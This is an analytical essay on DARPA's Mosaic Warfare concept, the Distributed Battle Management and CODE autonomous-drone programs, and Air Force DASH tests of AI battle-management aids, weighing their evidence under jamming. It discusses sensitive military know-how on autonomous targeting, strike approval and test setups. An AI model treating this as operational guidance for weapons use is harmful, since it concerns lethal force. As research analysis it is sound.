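Thomas Burns, who ran the office until 2018, and his deputy Dan Patt coined the name Mosaic Warfare. In *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, an article for the agency's 60th anniversary, Magnuson (2018) reported that Burns compared today's weapons to jigsaw pieces, because engineers design each one to fit a single place in a single picture. Tiles are simpler and fit together in many ways. In one example, four F-16s face four enemy fighters, and the commander sends four cheap uncrewed aircraft ahead of them with different sensors or weapons. The enemy must then deal with eight aircraft, and the commander can accept losing some of the uncrewed ones.

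In *Resourcing a Mosaic Force*, Predd, Schmid and colleagues (2022) at RAND, which does research largely for the US government, break Mosaic Warfare into three properties: fractionation, heterogeneity and composability. A fractionated force spreads its sensors, weapons and command posts across many platforms, whereas an F-35 carries all of them. A heterogeneous force mixes platforms that do different things. A composable force has no fixed design, so a commander can combine its parts at the time of the mission.

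Patt argues for splitting up platforms because it gives a commander more possible combinations. Four fighters that each find, choose and shoot their own targets give a commander four ways to attack. Four sensor aircraft, four command aircraft and four weapon carriers give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways, though the force still has only the weapons on its four carriers. If the enemy shoots down one sensor aircraft, 48 ways remain. Patt told Magnuson that such a force would still have options whatever the enemy did.

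This is true of losses but not of jamming. Each of the 64 ways needs two links, one from the sensor to the command aircraft and one from there to the weapon. If each link works half the time, independently of the others, 16 ways remain on average, still more than the self-contained fighters' four. If a jammer covers the whole area, none remain, while the fighters keep all four. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), the most detailed study of the concept, acknowledges that self-contained units are less vulnerable to disrupted communications and proposes retiring only a small fraction of them.

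### Connecting dissimilar systems

Many of these links would be missing even without a jammer. Magnuson mentioned reports that the F-22 and the F-35A, the Air Force's most advanced fighters, could not share data without compromising their stealth. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and building a custom connection for each pair would take far too long. With a common standard, each system would need only one connection, but every service and manufacturer would have to agree on the standard and modify its equipment.

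DARPA's STITCHES software translates between existing message standards, so systems don't need to share one. An engineer describes how a new system's messages correspond to those of a system already covered, and the software combines such conversions to translate between the new system and the others. Translation cannot restore a jammed link, however, or make the sender's data more accurate. If a sensor locates a launcher to within 500 meters and the missile needs it to within 20, the translated message will still be too imprecise to use.

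DARPA expected to reach the full concept in stages, according to *Distributed Kill Chains*, a RAND study by O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons. The Navy had already connected existing systems by hand in its NIFC-CA air defense project. DARPA's SoSITE program prepared systems for several configurations in advance. Later, commanders would pick from a playbook of combinations before a mission, and eventually they would compose new ones during a campaign. The DARPA chart adapted in the study listed the examples for these last two stages as still to be determined.

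### Command that follows the working links

Clark and colleagues propose context-centric C3 (command, control and communications), in which commanders would control the forces they can currently reach. Armed forces usually do the reverse, deciding who commands whom and then building a network to match.

A commander enters the tasks into a computer, with their location, timing, priority and acceptable risk, and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The control software identifies which units are in communication, and the commander chooses which of them to make available. The software then requests bids from those units, based on factors such as position, speed, condition and equipment. It simulates combinations of units and proposes one or more courses of action, each with units and tactics for every task. The commander approves one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.

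If jamming divides the force, the software splits it into cells, each under a person who can still communicate with the units in it. Related tasks stay within one cell, because two commanders out of contact might pursue them in conflicting ways. A junior officer could therefore end up commanding forces that a general's staff had been managing. Clark and colleagues want the software to stand in for that staff. Without it, they argue, junior officers acting only on their commander's intent would make poor decisions or fall back on habits that the enemy can predict.

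A follow-up study from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives a more exact rule for who commands. Command goes to the qualified human operator with the most direct links in the network, so a fighter pilot linked to seven units would command ahead of a ship's captain linked to three. If links kept dropping and returning, command could pass back and forth every few minutes, and an enemy able to jam selectively could influence who held it. The rule also provides no commander for a group made up entirely of uncrewed aircraft.

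### What a unit out of contact should know

Such a group would carry on with its last orders. Clark and colleagues propose that each unit know its task, its part in the approved plan, and when to report back. A unit would report when it finished its task, found the task impossible, or met an enemy force that the commander had asked to hear about. None of these reports can get through without a link, and the same problem arises with Miller's goals and plans.

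Until contact returns, the unit would use its own sensors and a model that predicts what other units are doing to stay out of their way. Clark and colleagues compare this to ride-hailing software and cite a Google patent on autonomous vehicles that predict the behavior of others. But a car mostly has to predict what vehicles it can see will do in the next few seconds, while a jammed aircraft may have to predict for an hour what teammates far beyond the range of its sensors are doing.

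Prediction could still help. In the earlier auction example, aircraft C lost contact, made a new plan alone and flew to a fuel depot that A was also going to visit. With a good model of A and B, C might have predicted A's choice and kept its old sites. But if A had crashed after C lost contact, C would have wrongly left the depot to A.

Mosaic Warfare encourages units to regroup during a mission, in combinations the enemy is not supposed to be able to predict. This also makes prediction harder for a unit that has lost contact, which must still predict the next combination correctly. The unit starts with an advantage over the enemy because it knows the commander's goals and may run the same software, but its information gets older as jamming continues.

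### The CSBA wargames

Clark and colleagues did their DARPA-sponsored study at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a policy research institute. Patt, one of the three, had helped invent the concept. They ran three wargames set in about 2035. In one, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an overthrow. In another, they confronted a regional power that was attacking its neighbors. In the hardest game, the task was to degrade a network of enemy radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya during a wider conflict in the Indian Ocean.

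The Traditional team had the force that the Pentagon then planned to own by 2035, and it planned operations in the usual way. The Mosaic team had a force of roughly equal total capability, which the researchers created by moving 10% of future procurement funding into more than $100 billion worth of smaller, simpler units. A command cell set the team's strategy, and three planning cells used a simplified stand-in for the control software, which offered them three courses of action at a time. Commanders who disliked all three could only change the tasks and try again. The enemy's actions followed a script, which the staff sometimes adjusted, rather than being chosen by a player. The staff calculated the results with a deterministic model.

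| Claim | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders can trust the software | Players accepted most of its proposals | The stand-in gave them little detail to question |
| A more complex force confuses the enemy | Mosaic forces allowed many more combinations | Nobody played the enemy |
| Commanders can do more at once | Mosaic teams ran more actions in parallel | They had more people planning |
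| Decisions are faster | Mosaic planning times were shorter and more consistent | Only the Mosaic team had planning software |
| Commanders can carry out their strategy better | Only the Mosaic team reached its objectives in the Indian Ocean game | The game assumed that the technology worked |

In the Indian Ocean game, both teams wanted to attack in many places at once. The Mosaic team accepted poor odds in scattered early attacks, then concentrated on the main missile sites, then spread out again. It reached its objectives after two of the three phases. It lost more units than the Traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much in total. The Traditional team lost so much early that it had to attack objectives one at a time, and it never finished.

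Clark and colleagues scored the complexity of each group of units by the number of ways to combine its sensors, command posts and weapons, so a force with more separate parts was almost bound to score higher. They acknowledge that the games did not establish whether greater complexity would degrade an enemy's decisions.

The result on speed is hard to interpret because the Mosaic team had both a different force and a different way of planning. Two more teams would have separated the effects of force and planning, one with the traditional force and planning software, the other with the split-up force and a human staff. Clark and colleagues concede that a planning tool might have sped up the Traditional team, but they argue that it would still have had to assemble its forces by hand. In the Indian Ocean game, the gap in the number of simultaneous actions narrowed without any software when returning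 players on the Traditional team left more of the detail to subordinate crews. The team's planning slowed again as losses mounted, and it spent so long on its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth.

The players' trust in the software is also weak evidence. They tended to compare proposals by a single figure of merit that somebody else had defined, and the researchers admit it was not a true measure of a force's capability.

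The games included jamming, but Clark and colleagues state openly that they assumed at least one unit in a Mosaic force could periodically reach the commander, neighbors would relay messages and all the equipment was compatible. They also assumed that engineers had solved the main problems of logistics, control software and autonomy. The games therefore suggest how commanders might use such software, but because of the communications assumptions, they don't show how a completely isolated group would behave.

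### Games with a live opponent

Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019), in *Mosaic Warfare*, describe two other series of games in which people played both sides. Paschkewitz managed the CSBA study for DARPA. In 12 games, Marine Corps University students had to delay an enemy brigade that outnumbered them five to one. In six of these, half of the students' force was uncrewed, and each time the students broke the brigade into smaller groups that they could defeat separately. Jensen and Paschkewitz give no comparable result for the six games with a conventional Marine force, so it is hard to say how much the uncrewed units helped.

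The other series was a tournament of 30 one-hour games in a simulated city, in which each team of two to five officers ran a company amid jamming and spoofing. Adding uncrewed systems tended to overwhelm these small teams, even though they had an automated planning tool. The teams that got the most from the uncrewed systems usually included an electronic warfare or communications specialist. Teams also had to give their main attack extra radio relays to keep it connected.

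Jensen and Paschkewitz reasonably take the overload as a reason to develop better software, but this means the concept depends on software that did not yet exist. They also report that several teams found decoys and feints worked only if the opponents understood the radio signals they picked up and reported them accurately. This is a bigger problem for the theory, because complexity can't overwhelm an enemy who doesn't notice it.

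### RAND's models

In 2019 DARPA asked RAND to test Mosaic Warfare's basic claims through modeling and simulation. RAND's *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* (2021) presents an agent-based model, a simulation in which each unit follows its own rules. RAND also produced a Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields and the stronger side on each battlefield wins it.

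A small example shows why splitting forces into smaller units can help. Suppose each side divides a total strength of 6 among three battlefields, but one side can move only blocks of 3 while the other can move single units. The side with blocks sends them to two battlefields chosen at random and leaves the third empty. The other side sends 4, 1 and 1. It wins two of the three battlefields unless its 4 lands on the empty one, so it wins a majority two times out of three.

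Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021), in *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, found that the advantage of splitting a force into smaller units shrinks as forces grow. That makes sense, because blocks of 3 are already fairly small in a force with a strength of 60. The advantage persists at any size if units have different capabilities and the battlefields respond to them differently. Random breakdowns mostly reduce the size of the force, though a small force that is split up can tolerate a higher failure rate. *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation*, a related RAND paper, reports that splitting up makes a force more robust to random failures when resources are scarce but not when they are plentiful.

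The model supports the claim that smaller units give a commander useful choices, at least under those conditions. It doesn't include radios, and random failure is a poor substitute for jamming. Grana and colleagues recommend more realistic games, for example with reusable sensors and a limited supply of missiles.

O'Donoughue and colleagues compared a Mosaic force to the human immune system. The analogy suggested that such a force could survive the loss of individual platforms, but might be inefficient, hard to command centrally and dependent on robust communication. An analogy can only suggest such weaknesses, but the dependence on communication would matter most under jamming.

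### RAND's acquisition game

DARPA also asked RAND whether the Pentagon could buy a Mosaic force quickly enough. *Acquiring a Mosaic Force* (Predd, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) describes a game about budgets and approvals. The game consisted of three half-day online sessions, which RAND staff ran twice among themselves and once with DARPA participants.

In one session, players read stories of successful purchases and worked out what would have to be true of today's system for each to happen. In the other two, they tried replacing that system with a joint mission office that held some of the buying authority the system now divides. One team played the office and the other played the armed services, regional commanders and the defense secretary's staff. They decided which projects to fund fully, which to keep alive and which to cancel.

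Predd and colleagues found that existing rules allow the Pentagon to buy individual systems of this kind, some of them quickly. But the fast routes are mostly exceptions and would not scale up to a whole force. Under the normal budget process, money becomes available roughly two years after the decision to spend it. The joint office made it easier to make divisive decisions, but it also risked delivering new equipment faster than the services could absorb it into training and maintenance.

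The game assumed that Mosaic Warfare was feasible and that the Pentagon had accepted it, so its results apply only to purchasing. But they reveal an obstacle that the CSBA games left out. If each new kind of unit takes years to arrive, software that can combine them within minutes is less useful.

### Logistics and responsibility

Small units can't carry much fuel and need transport to the fight. In the CSBA games, larger platforms carried them forward or they were already nearby, and the designers treated them as expendable. The designers justified simple resupply rules by saying that each scenario lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles (about 560 kilometers). By comparison, Guam, a major American base in the Pacific, is roughly 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan. For longer operations, Clark and colleagues suggest placing supplies in advance, using software to predict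 demand, and making parts on site, but they acknowledge that the subject needs more research.

Responsibility is harder to settle. A person sets the tasks and approves each plan, but that person may have inherited the units minutes earlier and may never have seen them used together. The players readily accepted proposals, which suggests that approval could become a formality. Clark and colleagues reply that the software should explain each proposal by showing how the units would move, how each would contribute and what communications they would need. Commanders would check proposals closely at first and rely on them more as the software built up a track record.

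That reply works when there is time to read the explanation. But speed is one of the concept's main attractions, and Clark and colleagues note that units can move, lose contact or be destroyed while a commander is deciding. The record could also mislead. The Hudson Institute study warns that an enemy could use feints to make a learning system treat bad tactics as successful.

### What became of the concept

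By 2026, elements of Mosaic Warfare were spread across separate programs. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's plan for connecting sensors and weapons across the services, and the Advanced Battle Management System is the Air Force's contribution. According to the Hudson Institute study, this approach is too rigid because designers have to define the architecture and its component systems in advance. DARPA worked on other elements in Gremlins, which launched small aircraft from larger ones, and in Distributed Battle Management, which developed decision aids for air combat with poor communication links. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters meant to accompany crewed ones, come closest to the 2018 example of F-16s with cheap companions. *Aligning Emerging Concepts and Capabilities with Mosaic Warfare*, an article written after Australia's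 2023 defense review, still presents the concept as something for the Australian military to adopt.

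## Tests of decision aids for air battle managers

The control software that Mosaic Warfare depends on would take over much of the work of air battle managers, the military specialists who direct aircraft in combat. They work in ground centers or aboard radar aircraft such as the E-3 Sentry, where they can follow a much wider area than any pilot. They assign aircraft to targets, warn pilots of threats and send them to tankers for fuel.

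One assignment can involve many choices, and finding everything it needs takes time. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, described a complicated task as needing one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a datalink.

If jamming cuts off the battle manager, pilots still have their own sensors and current assignments, but they no longer hear that a target has moved or that another flight has already hit it. An uncrewed aircraft that takes its assignments from the battle manager has to fall back on whatever was loaded before take-off. In Stone's *Comms down?*, Jarrod Kallberg of the defense contractor BAE Systems said that crews often have to call off a mission for this reason.

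### DARPA's Distributed Battle Management program

DARPA (2014) announced its Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program on February 21 of that year. Craig Lawrence, the program manager, wanted to go beyond existing algorithms, many of which assumed that communications would work. DARPA asked for decision aids, software that proposes actions and leaves the choice to a person. According to DARPA's program web page, *DBM*, the software would run on each aircraft and help airborne battle managers and pilots.

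BAE Systems built the two programs that DARPA tested. The Anti-Access Real-time Mission Management System (ARMS) handles distributed planning and control, helping pilots search airspace and engage air and ground targets. It includes software that matches weapons and sensors to targets. The Contested Network Environment Situational Understanding System (CONSENSUS) combines raw sensor data from several aircraft into one picture of the battle. It has no stated connection with the consensus phase of the auction algorithms. BAE's announcements don't explain how ARMS divides tasks, so it is unclear whether any of the guarantees for auctions apply to it.

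### One plan in several cockpits

DBM's software was meant to keep the same description of the mission and its status on every aircraft. A pilot who lost contact with the battle manager would then still have a plan on board and could take over someone else's role, which BAE Systems (2018) listed as a feature.

Suppose two fighters each direct two uncrewed aircraft against four missile launchers, with launchers 1 and 2 assigned to the western group and 3 and 4 to the eastern one. After the link between the fighters fails, the western group destroys its launchers early, ARMS proposes launcher 3 as its next target, and the western pilot approves. The eastern pilot's copy of the plan still shows launcher 3 as an eastern target, so both groups may attack it. While the link is down, a change to one copy does not reach the other, as with the auction lists during a network partition.

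When the link returns, perhaps only briefly, the copies have to match again. Kallberg said that DBM's software ranks messages by importance and can relay them through a third aircraft if two cannot reach each other directly. It also compresses the data. BAE later gave the name Information Broker to the component that manages this sharing, but did not explain in its announcements how messages are ranked.

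A hypothetical case shows why the order matters. The link between the two fighters comes back for two seconds and carries 10 kilobits a second, so 20 kilobits get through. The western fighter has this queue, oldest first:

| Message | Size (kilobits) |
|---|---|
| Old position reports | 40 |
| Western group has taken launcher 3 | 2 |
| Number of missiles left | 1 |
| New enemy fighter, with its course | 6 |
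| Photograph of launcher 1 after the strike | 4,000 |

If the software sends the oldest messages first, old positions fill the whole two seconds and the eastern pilot never learns about launcher 3. If it first sends the messages about the claim on launcher 3, the enemy fighter and the missile count, they take 9 kilobits and leave more than enough room for current positions.

The sender has to guess which news would change the other pilot's decisions, using a copy of the plan that has been out of date since the link failed. For example, the eastern group might already have given up on launcher 3 to avoid the enemy fighter, in which case its pilot most needs other news.

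### Flight tests and the contractor's account

DARPA ran the first flight tests with the Air Force Research Laboratory. They took 11 days and included seven live flights. Some runs mixed real and simulated elements, and others were entirely simulated. BAE announced the result in February 2018 without giving the dates of the flights. Lawrence, who worked for DARPA, told Stone that the software helped airmen maintain situation awareness and assign tasks, and that it worked out routes and payload schedules for the uncrewed aircraft.

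Neither account gives a measure of performance. Both omit how long the links were down, how many aircraft were real, how often two aircraft went for the same target, and how the same crews did without the software. Without these details, readers can't judge from the phrase "successfully demonstrated" how well the software worked.

The evidence for the later tests comes only from the contractor. BAE Systems' *Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program successfully concludes* (2020) lists three virtual events and one live flight event at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. It describes a final demonstration in April 2019, in which two fighter pilots planned a strike on ground targets with up to 14 uncrewed vehicles while several enemy aircraft threatened them. BAE does not say whether this was the live event or how many of the vehicles were real rather than simulated. DARPA's program page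 lists the program as complete, but mentions large-scale simulation and live flights only as plans for the second phase.

If the demonstration went as BAE described, each pilot directed as many as seven vehicles under attack, which would be a strong result for supervisory control. But the announcement has no figures for targets destroyed, aircraft lost or messages blocked. After DBM ended, DARPA's SoSITE program reused parts of the software.

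### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force's recent experiments with decision aids have produced much more data. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings battle managers and software companies together in Las Vegas for two weeks at a time. The companies write software for one kind of decision, and the organizers compare the results with those of people working without it. DefenseScoop reports that the decisions come from an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 choices.

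| Experiment | What the software had to do | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Suggest possible actions against a target or other object | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Pick the best weapon for a target | Under ten seconds | Accuracy on par with humans |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full plan | Under a minute, against about 19 for humans | Best tool 97% valid, humans 48% |
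| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | None given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Suggest actions and build plans | None given | None given |

The first experiment used four industry teams and one military team. Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an article for the service's public affairs office, that battle managers first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The software itself generated three times as many valid solutions as the people had alone. Since the unaided run always came first, some of the battle managers' gain in speed could be due to practice. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

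Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that in the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, more than anyone could read in that time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the software ranked the options by the commander's intent and the changing situation.

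Estimates of the speed gain vary with what people count. Ohlund put it at 16 times. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same team, said that staff produced three options in about 16 minutes while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software produced options 400 times as fast. These figures seem to leave out the time a person needs to check the options. If each check took two minutes, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three.

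Checking the recommendations matters because the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, a busy battle manager would have to find the three invalid options in every ten.

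*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, 48% of the plans made by people were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best tool. Seven teams took part, and the Air Force gave a score only for the best one. Comparing the best of seven tools with typical human performance favors the software, and using the average tool would have been fairer.

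The experiment was also harder for the human planners than their usual work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organizers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the people forgot parts of them. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could read them. Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that building plans is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

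Weather is another reason for caution about the 97%. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Henley's account does not mention cloud over a target, which was the problem in Claude's example from two months earlier, so the score may not show whether the developers had solved it.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three kinds of decision in an experiment called MASH, in which software from different companies used each other's output. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. In July, Ohlund said the data analysis was still ongoing, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Error rates matter more in a chain like this, because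 a later step can build on an earlier mistake. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

The most recent experiment added rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) places the experiment in July and reports that crews ran it with and without the companies' software, but the article gives no performance figures.

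### Planning with a poor link

None of the Air Force's accounts of these five experiments mentions battle managers losing contact with the aircraft they were directing. One problem in the third experiment involved an unexplained radio signal, but the planners only had to investigate it. They had the briefing data in front of them, and the developers often sat beside them. A battle manager whose communications were jammed would have old positions, missing reports and no way to tell which aircraft had received the last plan. Software's ability to recall every briefing document would not help with reports that never arrived.

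Faster planning could still help over a poor link. Suppose a link opens for three minutes and the battle manager learns that a launcher has moved. Software that proposes a new plan in ten seconds would leave more than two minutes to check the plan and send it out. A staff that needs 19 minutes would have to wait for the next opening, by which time the launcher may have moved again. The experiments make this use plausible, but none seems to have tested it.

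### The person who still chooses

In DBM and in the DASH experiments, a person made the final choice. Kallberg told Stone that an uncrewed aircraft would not have authority to release a weapon "without someone checking and saying that's okay". DBM therefore moved the decision from a distant battle manager to a nearby pilot, whose radio link to the aircraft is harder to jam. With the same radios, a signal is 400 times as strong at 20 kilometers as at 400 kilometers.

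The results therefore reflect the combined performance of the person and the software. If the software proposes a bad action 10% of the time and the pilot catches four out of five, the test records 2% bad actions, while the software alone would produce 10%. The pilot can also make the software look worse than it is by refusing good advice. According to The War Zone, a pilot in a DARPA test of cockpit AI turned the tool off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

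To learn how the software would perform alone, testers would need a record of every proposal, including rejected ones, and a judgment of what would have happened if the aircraft had carried each one out. The published accounts of DBM contain no such record. The DASH figures for valid options come closer because they are based on the software's own proposals, but those proposals were scored as plans on a screen, before an enemy or a failed link could interfere.

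DBM's tests are therefore better evidence about keeping a shared plan among several cockpits than about uncrewed aircraft operating on their own. Without a pilot in range, DBM's uncrewed aircraft could have kept flying and gathering information but could not have fired at anything new. BAE said the program aimed to keep pilots out of danger by sending uncrewed aircraft against the threats. But if jamming shortens radio range, the pilot has to fly closer to those threats to keep approving shots.

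## Flight tests of DARPA's CODE program

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment program (CODE) was for uncrewed aircraft that fly so far into defended territory that nobody may be able to communicate with them, whereas BAE's software relied on a pilot close enough to approve each shot. DARPA ran the program from 2014 to 2019 and tested it first in simulation, then over ranges in California and Arizona with up to six real aircraft at once.

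In its 2015 notice, DARPA asked for software that it could add to existing aircraft and would need little radio capacity. It also wanted one person to command six or more aircraft. In an invitation to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), the agency also counted cruise missiles and decoys as uncrewed aircraft. It said that missiles could not adapt to a changing situation, that other uncrewed aircraft needed large crews, and that aircraft near the enemy worked in isolation and depended on distant systems for navigation and communication.

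DARPA hoped that aircraft in a group could make up for one another's weaknesses. One with a long-range sensor could find a launcher and guide a cheaper aircraft toward it. Others could relay messages, help another aircraft work out its position without satellite navigation, or arrive in numbers too large for the defenses to engage them all.

Most of this depends on radio links between the aircraft, so CODE was designed on the assumption that an enemy would find those links harder to disrupt than the link home. Bradford Tousley, who headed the DARPA office that ran the program, defended the assumption in an interview for Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). He said that jamming a link between two missiles 300 meters apart is different from jamming one that spans 1,000 miles. He is right about missiles in formation, but aircraft that have split up to search may be tens of kilometers apart, which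 makes the advantage much smaller.

DARPA planned to share $54.3 million among contractors over three phases, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2016) and the 2018 edition list roughly twice that for the whole program, about $114 million for fiscal years 2015 to 2019, including the amounts then planned for the last two years.

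### How a commander set goals

DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) describes how the commander gives orders. The commander circles several aircraft on a map display and says "This is Group 1", then circles an area and says "Group 1 search this area." The software makes those aircraft into a team and divides the search among them. It also reassigns their earlier tasks to the aircraft outside the group, which a busy commander might forget to do.

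The software then displays the new plan and its likely effect on other objectives. Mission rules set beforehand determine whether the plan runs at once or waits for the commander's approval. For example, a commander might let the aircraft rearrange a search on their own but require approval for every attack.

Scharre describes a video of the interface from May 2016, in which a commander directs four groups of two to four aircraft. The commander orders one of them, Disco Group, to "search and destroy" all antiaircraft guns in a box drawn on the map. As the aircraft find suspected targets, the commander confirms what each one is. Confirming a target does not authorize an attack, so the group then submits a strike plan. In one case it reports 90% confidence that it has found an SA-12 missile system, and includes a photograph and a diagram showing the expected damage stopping just short of a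 hospital. The commander approves the strike by clicking "Yes".

Two of the supporting contractors had worked on interfaces like this one. Miller developed his playbook at Smart Information Flow Technologies. *A Multi-Modal Intelligent User Interface for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Platforms* describes Soar Technology's "Smart Interaction Device", which takes speech, gestures and sketches, asks questions when an order is unclear, and translates the result into commands for the aircraft. It is unclear how much of either company's earlier work went into CODE. The clarifying questions would be useful while the link works, because the aircraft cannot ask what an order meant after the link fails.

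Approving targets takes little radio capacity. According to Scharre, DARPA told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits a second back to the commander, about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. He estimates that a recognizable still picture of a military vehicle takes 10 to 20 kilobytes, so the link could carry one every two to three seconds. If six aircraft each found a suspected target at once, all six pictures would arrive within about 20 seconds. At a hundredth of that speed, one picture would get through in roughly three to five minutes.

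A person may therefore still be able to approve attacks over a degraded link, though slowly, but not over a denied one. DARPA's later statements about CODE usually cover both cases with the phrase "degraded or denied".

### Plays and behaviors

Jean-Charles Ledé, who managed CODE for DARPA, described its concept as "play-based tactics", which made it fairly easy to create new tactics for each mission, according to DARPA. The "search and destroy" order in the 2016 video works like a play whose settings are the group, the area and the type of target.

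In the first phase, the teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon selected about 20 autonomous behaviors between them. DARPA does not seem to have published the full list, but its 2016 budget document names several that it planned to develop:

- flying in formation and navigating together without satellite signals
- arriving at a moving target at the same time from several directions
- reassigning targets in order of priority after losing aircraft
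- searching with several types of sensor at once
- relaying messages, and dividing tasks with very short ones

These behaviors depend on communication to different degrees. Suppose four aircraft are 40, 50, 60 and 70 kilometers from a launcher and fly at up to 100 kilometers an hour. The farthest needs 42 minutes, so all four can agree to arrive then, each from its own direction. The other three slow down or take longer routes. If jamming then cuts every link, each aircraft still has its arrival time and direction, and the attack can go ahead as long as the launcher doesn't move.

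Reassigning targets after a loss is much harder because, as in the auction example, the other aircraft cannot easily tell whether a silent one has crashed or is only jammed. The budget document doesn't describe how CODE would distinguish the two cases.

DARPA has also published little about how the aircraft divided tasks. It wrote in 2016 that they would perform missions by "negotiating assignments", which suggests something like the bidding in the auction algorithms. Neither Lockheed Martin nor Raytheon seems to have published the method or its score function, so nobody outside the program can check whether those algorithms' guarantees apply.

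### Jamming by software

The most detailed technical account of the tests is *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the network to create the conditions for each test. The white force is the neutral side that runs a military exercise. Scheidt and colleagues worked on the network or the flight tests, so they had an interest in the program's success, but they are unusually specific about what was real and what was not.

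The network had one part on the ground and another on each aircraft's mission computer, alongside the CODE software. Everything entering or leaving the CODE software passed through the network's program, which could change, delay or delete it.

To simulate jamming, the ground system placed a jammer on the map and calculated its range from its power and position. The onboard program then removed or delayed incoming radio messages whenever the aircraft was within that range. The tests were better than most simulations of task allocation in one respect, because one jammer could cut off every aircraft in its range at once, and the aircraft could fly out of range again.

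Denying satellite navigation was harder to do safely. The network gave the CODE software a false position that drifted further from the true one over time, while the autopilot kept the correct position so that the aircraft would not fly somewhere dangerous. To keep the autopilot from hiding the effect of the drift, the network subtracted the position error from each order. For example, if the false position was 500 meters east of the true one and the software ordered a flight to a bridge, the network would send the aircraft to a point 500 meters west of the bridge, where an aircraft that had really lost satellite navigation would have flown. If the software detected the drift and corrected for it, the aircraft would reach the bridge.

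The testers also protected the aircraft from the CODE software. A small onboard computer, the Watchdog, passed on only commands from an approved list. It blocked any order to destroy the aircraft, for example. Another device monitored the real control link between the aircraft and its ground station. If that link failed for longer than a set time, the device disconnected the CODE equipment so that the aircraft could follow its proven lost-link procedure.

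If an aircraft had really lost its control link, the software built for that situation would have been switched off. This was a sensible precaution with experimental software, but it means CODE's aircraft never had to manage a real lost link during those tests. The evidence about communications failure comes entirely from simulated jamming. The radios between the aircraft were commercial products in their standard configuration, and nobody jammed them, so the tests also don't show how well such radios would hold up against an enemy.

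Scheidt and colleagues describe the test setup for the 2017 flights. The testers probably used a similar one later, since APL's software still supplied the threats and the loss of communications in 2019. In Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success*, program manager Reed Young described a test director's workstation with "software switches" for turning on the loss of communications.

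Virtual targets also made the tests easier because the aircraft did not have to recognize them in camera images. For the third phase, the network was to calculate whether an aircraft's camera could detect a simulated vehicle, then add the vehicle to the aircraft's data as a finished detection after the target-recognition software had processed the real images. Generating realistic images in flight would have been too complex. This method is adequate for testing how a group of aircraft divides up launchers it has found, but not for testing whether the aircraft can distinguish a launcher from a truck carrying pipes.

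### Simulation, China Lake and Yuma

| Stage | Where and when | Aircraft | What DARPA reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Simulation, results announced 2016 | None real | "Potential value" of collaboration, about 20 behaviors selected |
| Phase 2 | China Lake, California, April–May 2017 | One or two real and several virtual planned | Test infrastructure exceeded its objectives |
| Phase 3 series | Yuma, Arizona, three weeks, announced November 2018 | Up to 6 real and 24 virtual | Group attacked planned and unexpected targets without links or satellite navigation |
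| Final demonstration | Yuma, February 2019 | 6 real and up to 14 virtual | Objectives achieved, four runs |

DARPA said the first phase had demonstrated the potential value of collaborative autonomy in simulation, but gave no figures. According to its budget document, the contractors tested their software against key performance objectives in a simulation that ran faster than real time, so they presumably had figures.

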